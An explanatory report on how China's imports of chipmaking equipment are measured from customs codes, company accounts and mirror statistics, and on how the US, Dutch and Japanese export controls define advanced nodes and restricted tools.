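# How reliable are estimates of China's semiconductor equipment imports and technology lag for export controls?

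## What chipmaking tools are and what export controls need to know about them

Chipmaking tools are the machines that turn blank silicon wafers into computer chips. Laws and trade statistics usually call them semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME. They account for 70 to 80% of the capital spending on an advanced chip factory, or fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), testimony to Congress by a former US official who argues for tighter controls. World sales reached $135.1 billion in 2025, according to the industry association SEMI (2026). *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that five companies hold 80 to 85% of the market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

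Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have used this concentration to restrict what China can buy. Anyone judging whether the restrictions work, or where to extend them, needs to know how much equipment China buys abroad and how far its industry trails the leaders. Both figures are estimates, and much of their uncertainty comes from the machines themselves.

### From wafer to chip

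A fab builds a chip layer by layer. For each layer, one machine lays a thin film over the wafer, another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist, and an etcher cuts that pattern into the film. Cleaning tools strip off the remaining resist. At some layers, an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Planarization tools polish the surface flat, dozens of times per wafer, and inspection machines check for defects along the way. Packaging and testing follow the last layer, often in a different plant.

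The shares in the table are of worldwide revenue in 2024 and come from *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive* (2025) by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University. Those marked "c. 2021" come from older data that Lin gives in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*.

| Tool | What it does | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto resist | ASML; Netherlands 79%, Japan (Nikon, Canon) 17% |
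| Resist processing | Coats the wafer with resist and develops it | Tokyo Electron and Screen of Japan, 96% (c. 2021) |
| Deposition | Adds films, in some cases one atomic layer at a time | Applied Materials, Lam Research; US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% |
| Dry etch | Carves the pattern with ionised gas | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron; US 59%, Japan 29% |
| Wet etch and clean | Removes material and residue with liquids | Screen and Tokyo Electron, 72% (c. 2021) |
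| Ion implantation | Places charged atoms in the silicon | United States (c. 2021) |
| Planarization | Polishes the wafer flat | Applied Materials; US 60% |
| Inspection and measurement | Finds defects and checks dimensions | KLA, with Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron as rivals |
| Advanced packaging | Prepares chips for tight integration with one another | US 65%, Japan 15% |
| Test | Checks that finished chips work | Varies; Chinese firms lead in testers for simple chips |

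*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts Chinese toolmakers' share of the 2025 world market at from 0.2% in lithography to 12.6% in planarization. These shares are based on the companies' own revenue figures. ETO, the CSET project that publishes the data, assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent, so Mattson Technology, a US-based company owned by Beijing E-Town, counts as Chinese. The data also don't show where a tool went.

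The controls depend most on lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML sells, make their light by vaporising droplets of tin with a laser 50,000 times a second; each has more than 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to McGuire. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print through a film of water, are one step less advanced. ASML makes most of these and Nikon nearly all the rest. However, China Daily relayed a report that a Chinese company had begun production, in *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put the Chinese effort at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. Dry DUV machines and older types print coarser patterns.

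### Nodes, and how older machines reach newer ones

The industry names each generation of chip technology, or node, by a length, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 3 nm. The length no longer describes a feature on the chip, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area. The House committee calls logic chips (processors, including AI chips) "advanced" at 16/14 nm and below, "foundational" from there up to 40 nm, and "legacy" above that. For memory, the advanced class includes flash with 128 or more layers (McGuire gives 144) and DRAM, the working memory of computers, at roughly 18 nm or below.

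It would be convenient if each node needed its own lithography machine, since a list of purchases would then show what a country could make. The optics do set a limit on a single exposure. The finest pattern a machine can print follows the textbook formula

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25. An immersion DUV machine uses light of 193 nm and has an NA of 1.35, so it cannot go below about 36 nm. For an EUV machine, at 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, the floor is about 10 nm. The densest wiring on a 7 nm chip has a half-pitch of around 20 nm. One EUV exposure can print that, and one DUV exposure cannot.

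Fabs can use DUV tools to make patterns too dense for a single exposure by adding more patterning steps. A fab may split the pattern across two masks, each carrying every second line, and expose and etch the wafer twice. Or it may print a line, deposit a film along both its sides and etch the original away, which leaves two lines; repeating the process gives four. Each extra pass takes time because it adds deposition, etch and cleaning steps. It can also spoil chips, since all the passes must line up to within a few nanometres. To use invented numbers, if each of 30 extra passes spoiled 1% of the chips, only 74% would survive. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield, and a low yield raises the cost of each working chip.

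SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used DUV machines to make 7 nm chips for Huawei's phones, according to press reports that Lin cites. The House committee found that one ASML immersion model, the NXT:1980i, can produce 7 nm chips, though apparently with much lower efficiency and yield. It also found that three newer models can work at 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm. McGuire doubts that China could make 5 nm chips without EUV except at very low yields.

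The NXT:1980i is also an ordinary machine for a 28 nm fab. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, purportedly to make older kinds of chip, but the orders alone don't show whether that was true. The same problem arises with many etchers, deposition tools and implanters, which the industry calls node-agnostic.

### Why the line sits at 16/14 nm

US rules define advanced logic chips as those at 16/14 nm or below, or with a "non-planar" transistor. The transistor criterion largely explains the node threshold, because around this node most chipmakers replaced the flat transistor with the FinFET, in which the controlling electrode wraps around a raised fin of silicon. These structures require more capable tools, and CSET notes that nodes of 14 nm and below need especially precise deposition. Setting the threshold here lets a government restrict machines needed only for advanced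 production and leave the rest of the trade alone. The House committee writes that this was the intention behind the US list.

There was also a strategic reason to set the threshold at 16/14 nm rather than at the leading edge. SMIC had started 14 nm production in 2019, so controls on only the leading edge would have missed much of what China was already learning to make. In September 2022, weeks before the main US rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". These reasons do not make 16/14 nm a natural boundary. The House committee wants the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces US export controls, to restrict makers of logic chips at 45 nm and below, because military systems depend on those chips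 too.

### Two kinds of control

Country-wide controls apply to machines whose specifications meet set criteria, and nobody in China may buy these machines without a licence. Other controls apply to particular buyers, either because BIS has named them on its Entity List or because of what they do. For example, BIS restricts supplies to any fab that makes advanced chips.

The first controls targeted named buyers, and an early case showed how powerful they could be. BIS listed the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018. According to Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020), Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua's new plant the same day, engineers from KLA, Lam Research and ASML soon followed, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019. The table lists the main steps since then, most of which appear in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), McGuire's testimony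 or the House report.

| Date | Step | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | At US urging, the Dutch government withholds EUV machines from China | Machine |
| December 2020 | BIS lists SMIC, but presumes denial only for tools "uniquely required" at 10 nm and below | Buyer |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts tools for advanced nodes across China, and bars Americans from supporting advanced fabs | Both |
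| December 2022 | BIS lists the flash memory maker YMTC and the logic chipmaker PXW | Buyer |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands adopt country-wide lists; late in the year the Dutch restrict ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | Machine |
| October 2023 | BIS adds detail to its tool rules and requires licences for the NXT:1970i and 1980i at advanced fabs | Both |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts node-agnostic tools for certain fabs, lists 140 more Chinese entities and extends its rules to many foreign-made tools, with 33 countries exempt, Japan and the Netherlands among them | Both |
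| September 2025 | BIS extends listings to firms that listed entities own by half or more, then suspends the change for a year in November | Buyer |

The December 2024 extension relies on the foreign direct product rule, through which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with its technology. Because of the exemptions, allied toolmakers are mainly subject to their own governments' controls. According to McGuire, the allied country-wide lists match the American one, but the allies lack the American ban on supplying any tool to advanced fabs, and they largely do not restrict servicing or components.

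The US country-wide list covers over three dozen types of tool but not node-agnostic tools, so a Chinese fab that BIS has not listed can buy those freely. McGuire names unlisted fabs with ties to Huawei across the street from listed ones. He and the House committee would therefore put node-agnostic tools under country-wide control. This would hurt the older-chip business that the current controls were designed to spare, and the toolmakers that supply it.

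Toolmakers can get licences to sell even to listed companies. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22; the rest were pending or returned without a decision. A restricted tool in China may therefore have arrived legally.

### Import volume and lag

Import volume is the value or number of chipmaking tools that enter China from abroad in a given period. It helps indicate how much China's fabs still depend on foreign tools, and so how much new restrictions could cut off. But a high figure may mean that restricted tools are getting past the controls, that the controls are allowing tools for older types of chips as intended, or that Chinese buyers are stockpiling before new restrictions.

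Lag is the time between the leader reaching a milestone and China reaching it. If China has not reached the milestone yet, the time elapsed so far gives only a minimum. Policymakers want the figure to judge whether controls have held China back and how long it will be before Chinese substitutes make the controls moot. The choice of milestone can affect the estimate more than anything else. McGuire puts China three generations behind in the most advanced logic chips it can make, five behind at the node where it has capacity to spare, and nine behind if a fab had to use only Chinese tools.

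Outsiders can rarely date these milestones accurately. A phone on sale proves that its chip exists, but chipmakers keep their yields secret, and without that data it is hard to tell a small, costly run from steady commercial output. The House committee cites a US government assessment of no more than 200,000 Huawei Ascend AI chips in 2025, and an outside analysis that put one model alone at 800,000.

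Imports look easier to measure because every machine passes through customs. Customs officers file each one under an international HS code. Most chipmaking tools fall under heading 8486, which is divided into finer codes by function. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* uses these records to report that lithography drove most of the growth in China's 2023 imports, and that Singapore was the largest supplier of one class of deposition tool.

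Export control numbers classify the same goods by performance. Khan's table shows that in 2020 the US list covered ion implanters only if they delivered high currents of certain materials, deposition tools only of some types and for some films, and lithography scanners only if they used EUV. It did not cover etchers. The list has since grown, but it still classifies tools by performance. The rules distinguish ASML's newer immersion machines from the NXT:1980i by overlay, the accuracy with which one exposure lands on another, and the country-wide control applies at 1.5 nm or better. The HS code does not record overlay, so both kinds of machine enter the trade statistics as lithography equipment.

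A finer customs code would solve only part of the problem, because whether an NXT:1980i is controlled depends on which fab receives it, and published trade statistics do not name the buyer. No public dataset therefore records China's imports of controlled tools. The toolmakers know what they shipped and to whom. The House committee obtained these records from all five toolmakers but published them mostly as totals.

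## Counting imports from Chinese customs records

The most widely quoted totals for China's chipmaking equipment imports come from Chinese customs records. Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) gives the latest annual figure, a record $51.1 billion in 2025, up 4% from 2024. Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, adds up imports under a fixed list of customs codes. It has published the list, so outsiders can break the total down by code.

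### From a declaration to an annual total

A company that imports an etcher into China files a customs declaration stating the type of good, the quantity, the value and the country it came from. The company identifies the type with a six-digit HS code, plus two digits that China adds to divide the HS categories further. Some goods need ten digits on the declaration, but the published statistics generally stop at eight.

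Heading 8486 covers machines "used solely or principally" for making semiconductor ingots and wafers, semiconductor devices, integrated circuits or flat-panel displays. It also covers certain machines for making photomasks or packaging chips, and parts for all these machines. Classification depends on a machine's main use, not on its age or performance.

The declared value of an import is based on the price the buyer pays, plus freight and insurance to the Chinese border. The country listed is less reliable than the value, because many US and Japanese companies build or store tools in third countries.

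The customs agency then adds up the declarations and publishes the results monthly. Detailed figures take about three weeks. For example, the agency released those for November 2022 on 21 December, according to Yuan's *China's imports of chip making equipment drop by 36.8% in value*. Commercial databases collect these figures from many countries, and Silverado takes its data, in US dollars, from one of them, Global Trade Tracker. Analysts then decide which customs codes count as chipmaking tools, and their choices differ.

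### Silverado's six codes

In *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (March 2024), Silverado listed the six-digit customs codes that cover mainly chipmaking equipment.

| Code | What it covers | What blurs the count |
|---|---|---|
| 8486.10 | Machines for making ingots and wafers | Solar wafers need similar machines |
| 8486.20 | Machines for making semiconductor devices and integrated circuits | Solar cells are semiconductor devices too |
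| 8486.40 | Machines for making photomasks, packaging chips and handling wafers | Covers several stages of production at once |
| 8486.90 | Parts and accessories for everything in heading 8486 | Includes parts of flat-panel machines |
| 9030.82 | Instruments for measuring or checking wafers and devices | Mostly electrical testers, many for finished chips |
| 9031.41 | Optical instruments for inspecting wafers, devices and photomasks | Some of this equipment has other codes |

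The list excludes 8486.30, the code for complete flat-panel machines, but still counts their parts because a single code covers parts for all machines under heading 8486.

Silverado does not estimate how much solar equipment its total includes. The amount may be modest, because Chinese companies are the world's largest makers of solar manufacturing equipment, so China has less need to import it. Re-imports, which are goods that left China and came back, are easier to measure. They came to $244 million in 2023, or 0.6% of that year's $42.5 billion total.

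The omissions are harder to measure. Under the HS, a component that is a recognised product in its own right usually has its own heading, even if the buyer will install it in an etcher. A vacuum pump shipped separately is counted with other pumps under 8414, valves fall under 8481, and electron microscopes, which fabs use to examine defects, fall under 9012. Including these headings in full would also count pumps for food factories and microscopes for universities, so Silverado leaves them out. Its total therefore understates what China's chip industry buys abroad, particularly the components that Chinese toolmakers need for their own machines.

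Silverado applied the same six codes to other countries' reported exports to China in 2023 and got $42.3 billion, almost exactly the Chinese figure. This is some evidence that the trade was recorded accurately, but it doesn't show whether the codes were well chosen, because both totals use the same ones.

Silverado's series starts at about $9 billion in 2014. An error of a few billion dollars would not change the conclusion that imports have grown since then, provided the error stayed roughly constant. An error of that size would matter a great deal to a claim about the 4% rise in 2025, which was only $2 billion.

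### How far the choice of codes moves the total

November 2022 was the first full month after the main US rule. investingLive's *China chip equipment imports plunged 40% y/y in November* (2022) cited a Wall Street Journal figure of $2.3 billion for that month's imports, down 40% from a year earlier. Yuan reported the customs agency's figure for "semiconductor manufacturing equipment" as 13.23 billion yuan ($1.89 billion), down 36.8%. Within that category, machines for making semiconductor devices and integrated circuits accounted for $1.32 billion, down 30.2%. The largest of these figures for the same month is about 75% above the smallest, but all three show a steep fall in imports.

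Annual totals based on the same customs agency's data differ less. TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025) cites the Chinese consultancy JW Insights' count of $47.1 billion for 2024, while Silverado's figures imply about $49.1 billion. That gap is as large as the increase Silverado found in 2025, so comparing JW Insights' 2024 figure with Silverado's 2025 figure would give growth of 9% instead of 4%.

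*全球半导体:中国半导体设备进口追踪报告* (Scemama, Arya and colleagues, 2025), Bank of America's monthly tracker, sorts Chinese customs data by type of tool, so we can estimate what each group of codes contributes. For January to October 2025, it lists $32.2 billion of front-end equipment, which processes the wafer, including $3.8 billion for inspection and measurement. It also lists $3.7 billion for packaging equipment, $1.3 billion for making blank wafers and $2.9 billion for flat-panel machines. The table below multiplies these figures by 12/10 to approximate a full year and places Silverado's published total among them.

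| What the total includes | Approximate imports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Front-end machines, without inspection | $34 billion |
| The above, plus wafer-making and packaging machines | $40 billion |
| The above, plus inspection and measurement | $45 billion |
| The above, plus parts and testers (Silverado's six codes) | $51.1 billion |
| The above, plus flat-panel machines | $55 billion |

This reconstruction is rough because it assumes that November and December were average months, and because the bank's categories may not match the HS codes exactly. The $6.5 billion for parts and testers is what remains of Silverado's total, so it includes any error in the rows above. October's figures provide a check. The bank's total for that month was $4.6 billion, and its named categories leave about $0.5 billion for spare parts and testers. That is 12% of the month's imports excluding flat-panel machines,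 compared with 13% in the reconstruction for the year.

Leaving out parts, testers and inspection equipment would cut the 2025 total by about $11 billion, or a fifth. Excluding parts makes sense when estimating how many new production lines China is equipping, since many parts keep existing machines running. But an estimate of how much a ban on foreign components would hurt China's fabs has to include them, and should probably also include the pumps and valves recorded under other customs headings.

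The choice of customs codes also affects the measured growth rate. By the bank's figures, front-end imports rose 7% in the first ten months of 2025. Including wafer-making and packaging machines hardly changes this rate, but imports of flat-panel machines rose 55%, and including them would lift overall growth to about 9%.

The effect can be larger for a single supplier. Silverado puts the US share of China's 2025 imports at 9%, or $4.6 billion. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, which carries a Nikkei Asia analysis of Chinese customs data, puts direct imports from the United States at about $2 billion. It ranks the United States behind Malaysia, which supplied $3.4 billion, while Silverado ranks the United States fourth among all suppliers. The most likely explanation is that Nikkei counted complete machines, while Silverado also counted parts and instruments. In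 2023 the United States was China's largest supplier of tool parts and one of its largest suppliers of optical inspection equipment. Using the lower figure to measure US leverage would leave out much of what American companies still ship directly.

### What the eight-digit lines add

China adds two digits to the code 8486.20 to classify machines by function. Chemical vapour deposition, which grows a film from gases, and physical vapour deposition, which coats the wafer with material from a solid source, have separate codes. So do dry plasma etching, heat treatment and ion implantation. Lithography has two codes, 8486.20.31 for step-and-repeat aligners and 8486.20.39 for other machines that project or draw circuit patterns. Because the extra digits are national, the same eight-digit code may not mean the same thing in Japanese or Dutch statistics.

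These lines can show changes that don't appear in the total. In the bank's figures for January to October 2025, etching imports rose 45% to $6.6 billion and deposition imports rose 13% to $7.2 billion, while lithography imports fell 10% to $7.6 billion. Excluding lithography, front-end imports grew by about 14%, twice the published rate for all front-end imports.

Combining a product category with an exporting country can come close to identifying the seller. From January to July 2023, China imported $2.58 billion of lithography machines from the Netherlands, 64.8% more than a year earlier, according to a JW Insights analysis reported by Shen (2023). Nearly all of them came from ASML. Few other combinations point so clearly to one company, since several companies in Japan and the United States sell etchers and deposition tools.

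The records also include quantities. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet, counted 40 Dutch lithography machines entering China in 2019, 57 in 2020, 93 in 2021, 78 in 2022 and 176 in 2023. These counts exclude step-and-repeat aligners, which DIGITIMES listed separately but Silverado includes in its definition of lithography.

In customs data, the best indication of a machine's model is the average price, which is value divided by quantity. In November 2023 China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines worth $762.7 million, or $47.7 million each on average, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*. That average rules out a shipment of only cheap older machines, but it is consistent with either 16 mid-priced machines or a mix of expensive immersion scanners and much cheaper dry ones. Only the immersion scanners would matter much for 7 nm production.

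The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a think tank that wants a complete ban on sales of immersion scanners to China, tried to count these machines by model. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports that it estimated Chinese chipmakers had received 343 since 2012, including 270 of the NXT:1980i. About 179 of that model arrived in 2024 and 2025, which leaves at most about 164 immersion scanners for all the years before. DIGITIMES counted 444 Dutch lithography machines in the customs figures for 2019 to 2023 alone. If both counts are right, most of those 444 were not immersion scanners, unless many immersion scanners went to foreign-owned fabs, which the think tank may not have counted.

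WinFuture notes that ASML's published accounts cannot confirm the think tank's numbers, and it is unclear how many of the machines still run. Customs values allow a loose check. The think tank puts spending on the 179 machines at more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each, which implies nearly €6 billion for 2025. That is possible, since China's lithography imports from all countries reached $7.6 billion in the first ten months of that year, but many other mixes of machines would also fit within that total.

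Even a perfect count by model would leave open which node each scanner will serve.

### Prices, currencies and used machines

Customs values measure spending, which can change even when the number of machines does not. By Yuan's figures, the number of imported machines for making semiconductor devices and integrated circuits rose 7.9% in the first eleven months of 2022 while their total value fell 6.8%, so the average price per machine fell.

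Unit counts are no more reliable, because the customs agency's broader category mixes very different machines. It included 70,426 machines in those eleven months. The 15,765 in the narrower group averaged about $1 million each, and the rest averaged about $170,000. A surge in imports of small packaging machines could therefore sharply raise the unit count without much effect on advanced production.

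The HS has no separate code for used chipmaking tools, so customs records a second-hand scanner under the same code as a new one, at a lower price, even if it can print the same patterns. A total in dollars will therefore understate the capability China gains if its fabs buy second-hand tools. Prices can also mislead when buyer and seller belong to the same group, for example when a chipmaker moves a tool from a fab at home to its fab in China. The company then has to work out the declared value itself, because no outside buyer has paid a price.

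Analysts sometimes make avoidable errors when converting currencies. Yuan converted 179.37 billion yuan of imports for January to November 2022 into $25.67 billion, using a rate of about 7 yuan to the dollar, close to the rate in December, when the article appeared. The average rate over the eleven months was roughly 6.7, which would give $26.8 billion. The difference is 4%, as large as Silverado's growth rate for 2025. Silverado avoids this error by using the dollar series from the start. Dollar totals still change with the value of the yen and the euro, because toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands set many of their prices in those currencies.

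A single month's imports are weak evidence of a trend. The September 2025 edition of the Bank of America tracker, in Reportify's *China Semicap Imports Tracker* (2025), shows imports of $7.1 billion, up 68% from August. In October they fell 36%, to $4.6 billion. Lithography machines are so expensive that a few deliveries can account for much of a monthly change. At the average price from November 2023, if ten machines clear customs on the last day of a month instead of the first day of the next, nearly half a billion dollars of imports shifts to the earlier month. The customs agency can also revise monthly figures after their first release, so adding up figures from old press reports may not give the same total as the current annual series.

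### Whose fabs the tools enter

China's import total covers all equipment entering the country, including equipment for foreign-owned fabs. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix runs a large fab in Wuxi, Samsung runs one in Xi'an, and TSMC of Taiwan makes chips in Nanjing. The equipment they import counts toward the total just as SMIC's does. The total is therefore appropriate for a study of manufacturing in China, but it overstates Chinese companies' purchases in a study of what those companies can make. Neither the six-digit codes nor the eight-digit lines allow an analyst to exclude the foreign-owned fabs.

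Location helps a little, since Chinese customs data also record where in China goods are going. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) uses these records to show imports becoming more concentrated in Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing, where Chinese chipmakers have been building. *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, similarly tracks SK Hynix's Wuxi fab through memory chip exports from the area. Equipment is harder to assign to a company, because Wuxi also has fabs belonging to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong, and a tool importer may register in one city and install its machines in another.

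### The figures for 2026

China changed some of its import tariffs and tariff lines on 1 January 2026. The customs agency's notice, *关于执行 2026 年关税调整方案及有关事宜的公告* (海关总署, 2025), also splits some ten-digit declaration codes where only part of a tariff line qualifies for a particular tax treatment. Revisions like these can change the imports recorded under a line even when trade hasn't changed, because goods may move from one line to another. An analyst comparing 2026 with 2025 should therefore check that each line still covers the same machines.

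The product detail remained available after the changes. SemiAnalysis could still separate deposition, lithography and etching equipment in the data for April 2026, and split inspection equipment by country. At least until then, China had not responded to export controls by withholding these figures.

In those data, China's tool imports were 13% lower in January to April 2026 than a year earlier, and 7% lower in April alone. South Korea's imports rose 38% and Taiwan's rose 28% over the same four months, so a worldwide slump cannot explain the fall.

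| Chinese imports, January to April 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| All tools in SemiAnalysis's count | −13% |
| Lithography | −28% |
| Etching | −15% |
| Deposition | +1% |
| Wire bonders (packaging machines), by number | +93% |

SemiAnalysis builds its total from equipment for bare wafers, chip manufacturing, and packaging and photomasks. This is narrower than Silverado's list, and imports of parts may not have fallen at the same rate as imports of machines. If Silverado's total fell by 13% over the whole year, it would be about $44 billion, slightly above the 2023 level. Toolmakers were more pessimistic, and most expected their sales to China to drop by about 25% in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

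China's lithography imports in April 2026 were the lowest for any month since 2019 in dollar terms. This could be because licensing tightened or because fabs had already bought the scanners they needed. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that 179 scanners of one model arrived in the two years before.

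## Working out whose tools are crossing the border

A government can restrict only the toolmakers within its legal reach, so it needs to know whose tools China is importing. Published Chinese customs data list a country for each import but not the seller. For an American company's tool, that country is often Singapore or Malaysia.

### Three countries for one tool

An imported tool can be classified by the country it shipped from, its legal country of origin or its seller's home country. All three are usually the Netherlands for an ASML scanner, but they often differ for an American company's tool.

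A product's country of origin is where it was made. When several countries contribute, China assigns it to the last one that carried out substantial processing, according to the definitions in the Chongqing Statistical Yearbook's *Foreign Economic Relations, Trade and Tourism* (2022). If final assembly in Malaysia meets that test, the tool's full value counts as Malaysian, even if its most expensive modules came from California.

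Suppose Lam Research builds an etcher in Malaysia, stores it in Singapore and then sells it to a fab in Wuxi. If the Malaysian export declaration gives Singapore as the destination, the records will look like this:

| Record | Where the etcher appears |
|---|---|
| China's import statistics | Import from Malaysia |
| Malaysia's export statistics | Export to Singapore |
| Singapore's export statistics | Re-export to China |
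| US export statistics | Nowhere |
| Lam's accounts | Revenue from China |

China Customs (2008) explains in a methods note that it reports imports by country of origin. It also records the country of consignment, where the goods were shipped from, as additional information. China's customs statistics regulation, revised in 2022, still lists both. It also lists the importer's name, but the published tables omit it.

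News reports often blur country of origin and country of consignment. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* (2026) ranks suppliers "by shipment origin", and Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, described Nikkei's US figure as "direct U.S.-origin shipments". A US-made tool shipped through a Singapore warehouse counts as American in data by origin but as Singaporean in data by consignment. China's standard series goes by origin, so Nikkei's figures probably do too.

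### What Nikkei found for 2025

Nikkei's analysis gives 2025 imports and growth rates for three suppliers, from which we can work out the approximate 2024 values.

| Supplier | 2025 imports | Change from 2024 | Implied 2024 imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $2 billion | Down more than 34% | About $3 billion |
| Singapore | $5.7 billion | Up more than 17% | About $4.9 billion |
| Malaysia | $3.4 billion | More than doubled | Under $1.7 billion |

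Imports from the United States were the lowest since 2017. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei that imports from Southeast Asia rose mainly because US toolmakers were expanding their factories there. Lam was adding capacity in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA already had plants in Singapore.

Other evidence fits this explanation. Lam's property, equipment and leased assets in Southeast Asia grew from $339 million in mid-2023 to $451 million two years later, according to Lam's *Segment, Geographic Information, and Major Customers* (2025). Etchers are Lam's main product, and Malaysia and Japan were China's two largest suppliers of dry plasma etchers in 2023.

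However, a shift of production out of the United States cannot explain all of the growth in imports from Singapore and Malaysia. Those imports rose by at least $2.5 billion in 2025, while imports from the United States fell by only about $1 billion. American companies may have used factories in Southeast Asia to fill new orders, and other companies with factories there may also have sold more.

The 34% fall can't be used to measure the effect of export controls, because China also imposed new tariffs on US goods in 2025. These tariffs depend on where a tool is made, so they gave Chinese buyers a reason to prefer an American company's Malaysian-built tool to the same tool built in the United States. Applied Materials' *2025 annual report* (2025) notes, though, that some trade measures were followed by limited exemptions or pauses.

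### From $2 billion to $19 billion

Applied reported $8.5 billion of revenue from China in its 2025 fiscal year, and Lam reported $6.2 billion. KLA's figure was $4.0 billion, according to Bullfincher's *KLA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. These add up to $18.8 billion, the "nearly $19 billion" that Nikkei compared with the customs figures. All three companies assign revenue to the customer's location, so a tool sold to a customer in China counts as revenue from China whether it comes from Malaysia or California.

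The gap between this revenue and Nikkei's figure for direct US imports is $16.8 billion. Public data allow only a rough division of it.

**Factories in Southeast Asia.** Singapore and Malaysia together supplied $9.1 billion of the equipment in Nikkei's count, so imports from factories there can account for at most 54% of the gap. The true share is lower because other companies also build tools in the two countries, including the Dutch toolmakers ASM in Singapore and Besi in Malaysia. Customs data do not show how much each company contributed.

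**Services and spare parts.** Applied's services segment brought in 23% of its worldwide revenue in fiscal 2025. Lam's equivalent business brought in 38%, based on figures in Stock Analysis' *Lam Research Corporation (LRCX)*. Neither company breaks this revenue down by country. If the mix in China matched the worldwide mix, and KLA's share was the same as Applied's, the three companies' revenue from these businesses in China would have been about $5 billion.

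That estimate could be far off. US rules restrict support for advanced Chinese fabs, which may reduce the share of services in China. Both companies also include some older types of equipment in these segments, and customs would record that equipment as ordinary machines. Spare parts are also recorded, under their own customs code. Only repair work, software and similar services never appear in import statistics.

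Lam's and KLA's fiscal years end in June, so half of their fiscal 2025 falls in calendar 2024. Applied's fiscal year ends in late October. According to Stock Analysis, Lam's China revenue was $6.2 billion for the year to June 2025 but $6.9 billion for the year to September, so moving Lam's figures closer to the calendar year makes the gap $0.7 billion larger. Deliveries and revenue can also fall in different periods, since Applied's order backlog includes some tools it has shipped but not yet booked as revenue.

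| Part of the $16.8 billion gap | Approximate size | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from Singapore and Malaysia | At most $9.1 billion | Includes other companies' tools |
| Services, spare parts and some older machines | $5 billion | Assumes China matches the worldwide mix |
| Fiscal years | Lam's dates widen the gap by $0.7 billion | Applied's and KLA's effects are unknown |
| Everything else | $2.5 billion or more | Depends on both estimates above |

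The last row includes tools from factories in other countries. Applied also manufactures in Taiwan and Israel. KLA's *Segment Reporting and Geographic Information* (2025) lists plants in Singapore, Germany, Israel and China. A tool that KLA builds in China may never appear as an import. Applied's revenue also includes machines for making displays, and counts of chipmaking tools usually exclude those.

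The choice of customs codes probably matters too. Silverado's broader count of imports from the United States, $4.6 billion, would shrink the gap to $14.2 billion, partly because it includes spare parts that the table puts under services. KLA's position is especially uncertain because its main product, optical inspection tools, has a code outside heading 8486. If Nikkei counted only heading 8486, it missed most of KLA's sales, wherever KLA built the tools.

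Offshore factories therefore probably account for the largest part of the gap, but nobody can calculate their exact share from customs data and company accounts. The accounts do show that American companies' sales in China fell much less than China's imports from the United States. Applied's China revenue fell 16% in fiscal 2025 and Lam's fell about 1%. Their combined China revenue fell 10%.

### Comparing both sides of the trade

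Mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods, are another way to test the country figures. Silverado's 2023 comparison, in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, found nearly the same world total from both sides, but the figures for individual suppliers often differed.

| Supplier | China's recorded imports | Supplier's recorded exports | Exports minus imports |
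|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $11.1 billion | $11.1 billion | 0 |
| Netherlands | $7.5 billion | $6.8 billion | −$0.7 billion |
| Singapore | $6.9 billion | $9.0 billion | +$2.1 billion |
| United States | $5.9 billion | $5.3 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| South Korea | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion | 0 |
| Malaysia | $2.0 billion | $0.7 billion | −$1.3 billion |
| Hong Kong | None shown | $2.4 billion | About +$2.4 billion |

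China's figures should normally be slightly higher, because exporting countries generally leave out the freight and insurance that China's import values include. This could explain part of the Dutch and American gaps but probably not all of them. To account for the whole Dutch gap, freight and insurance would have to add about 10% to the price, or $5 million for a $50 million scanner.

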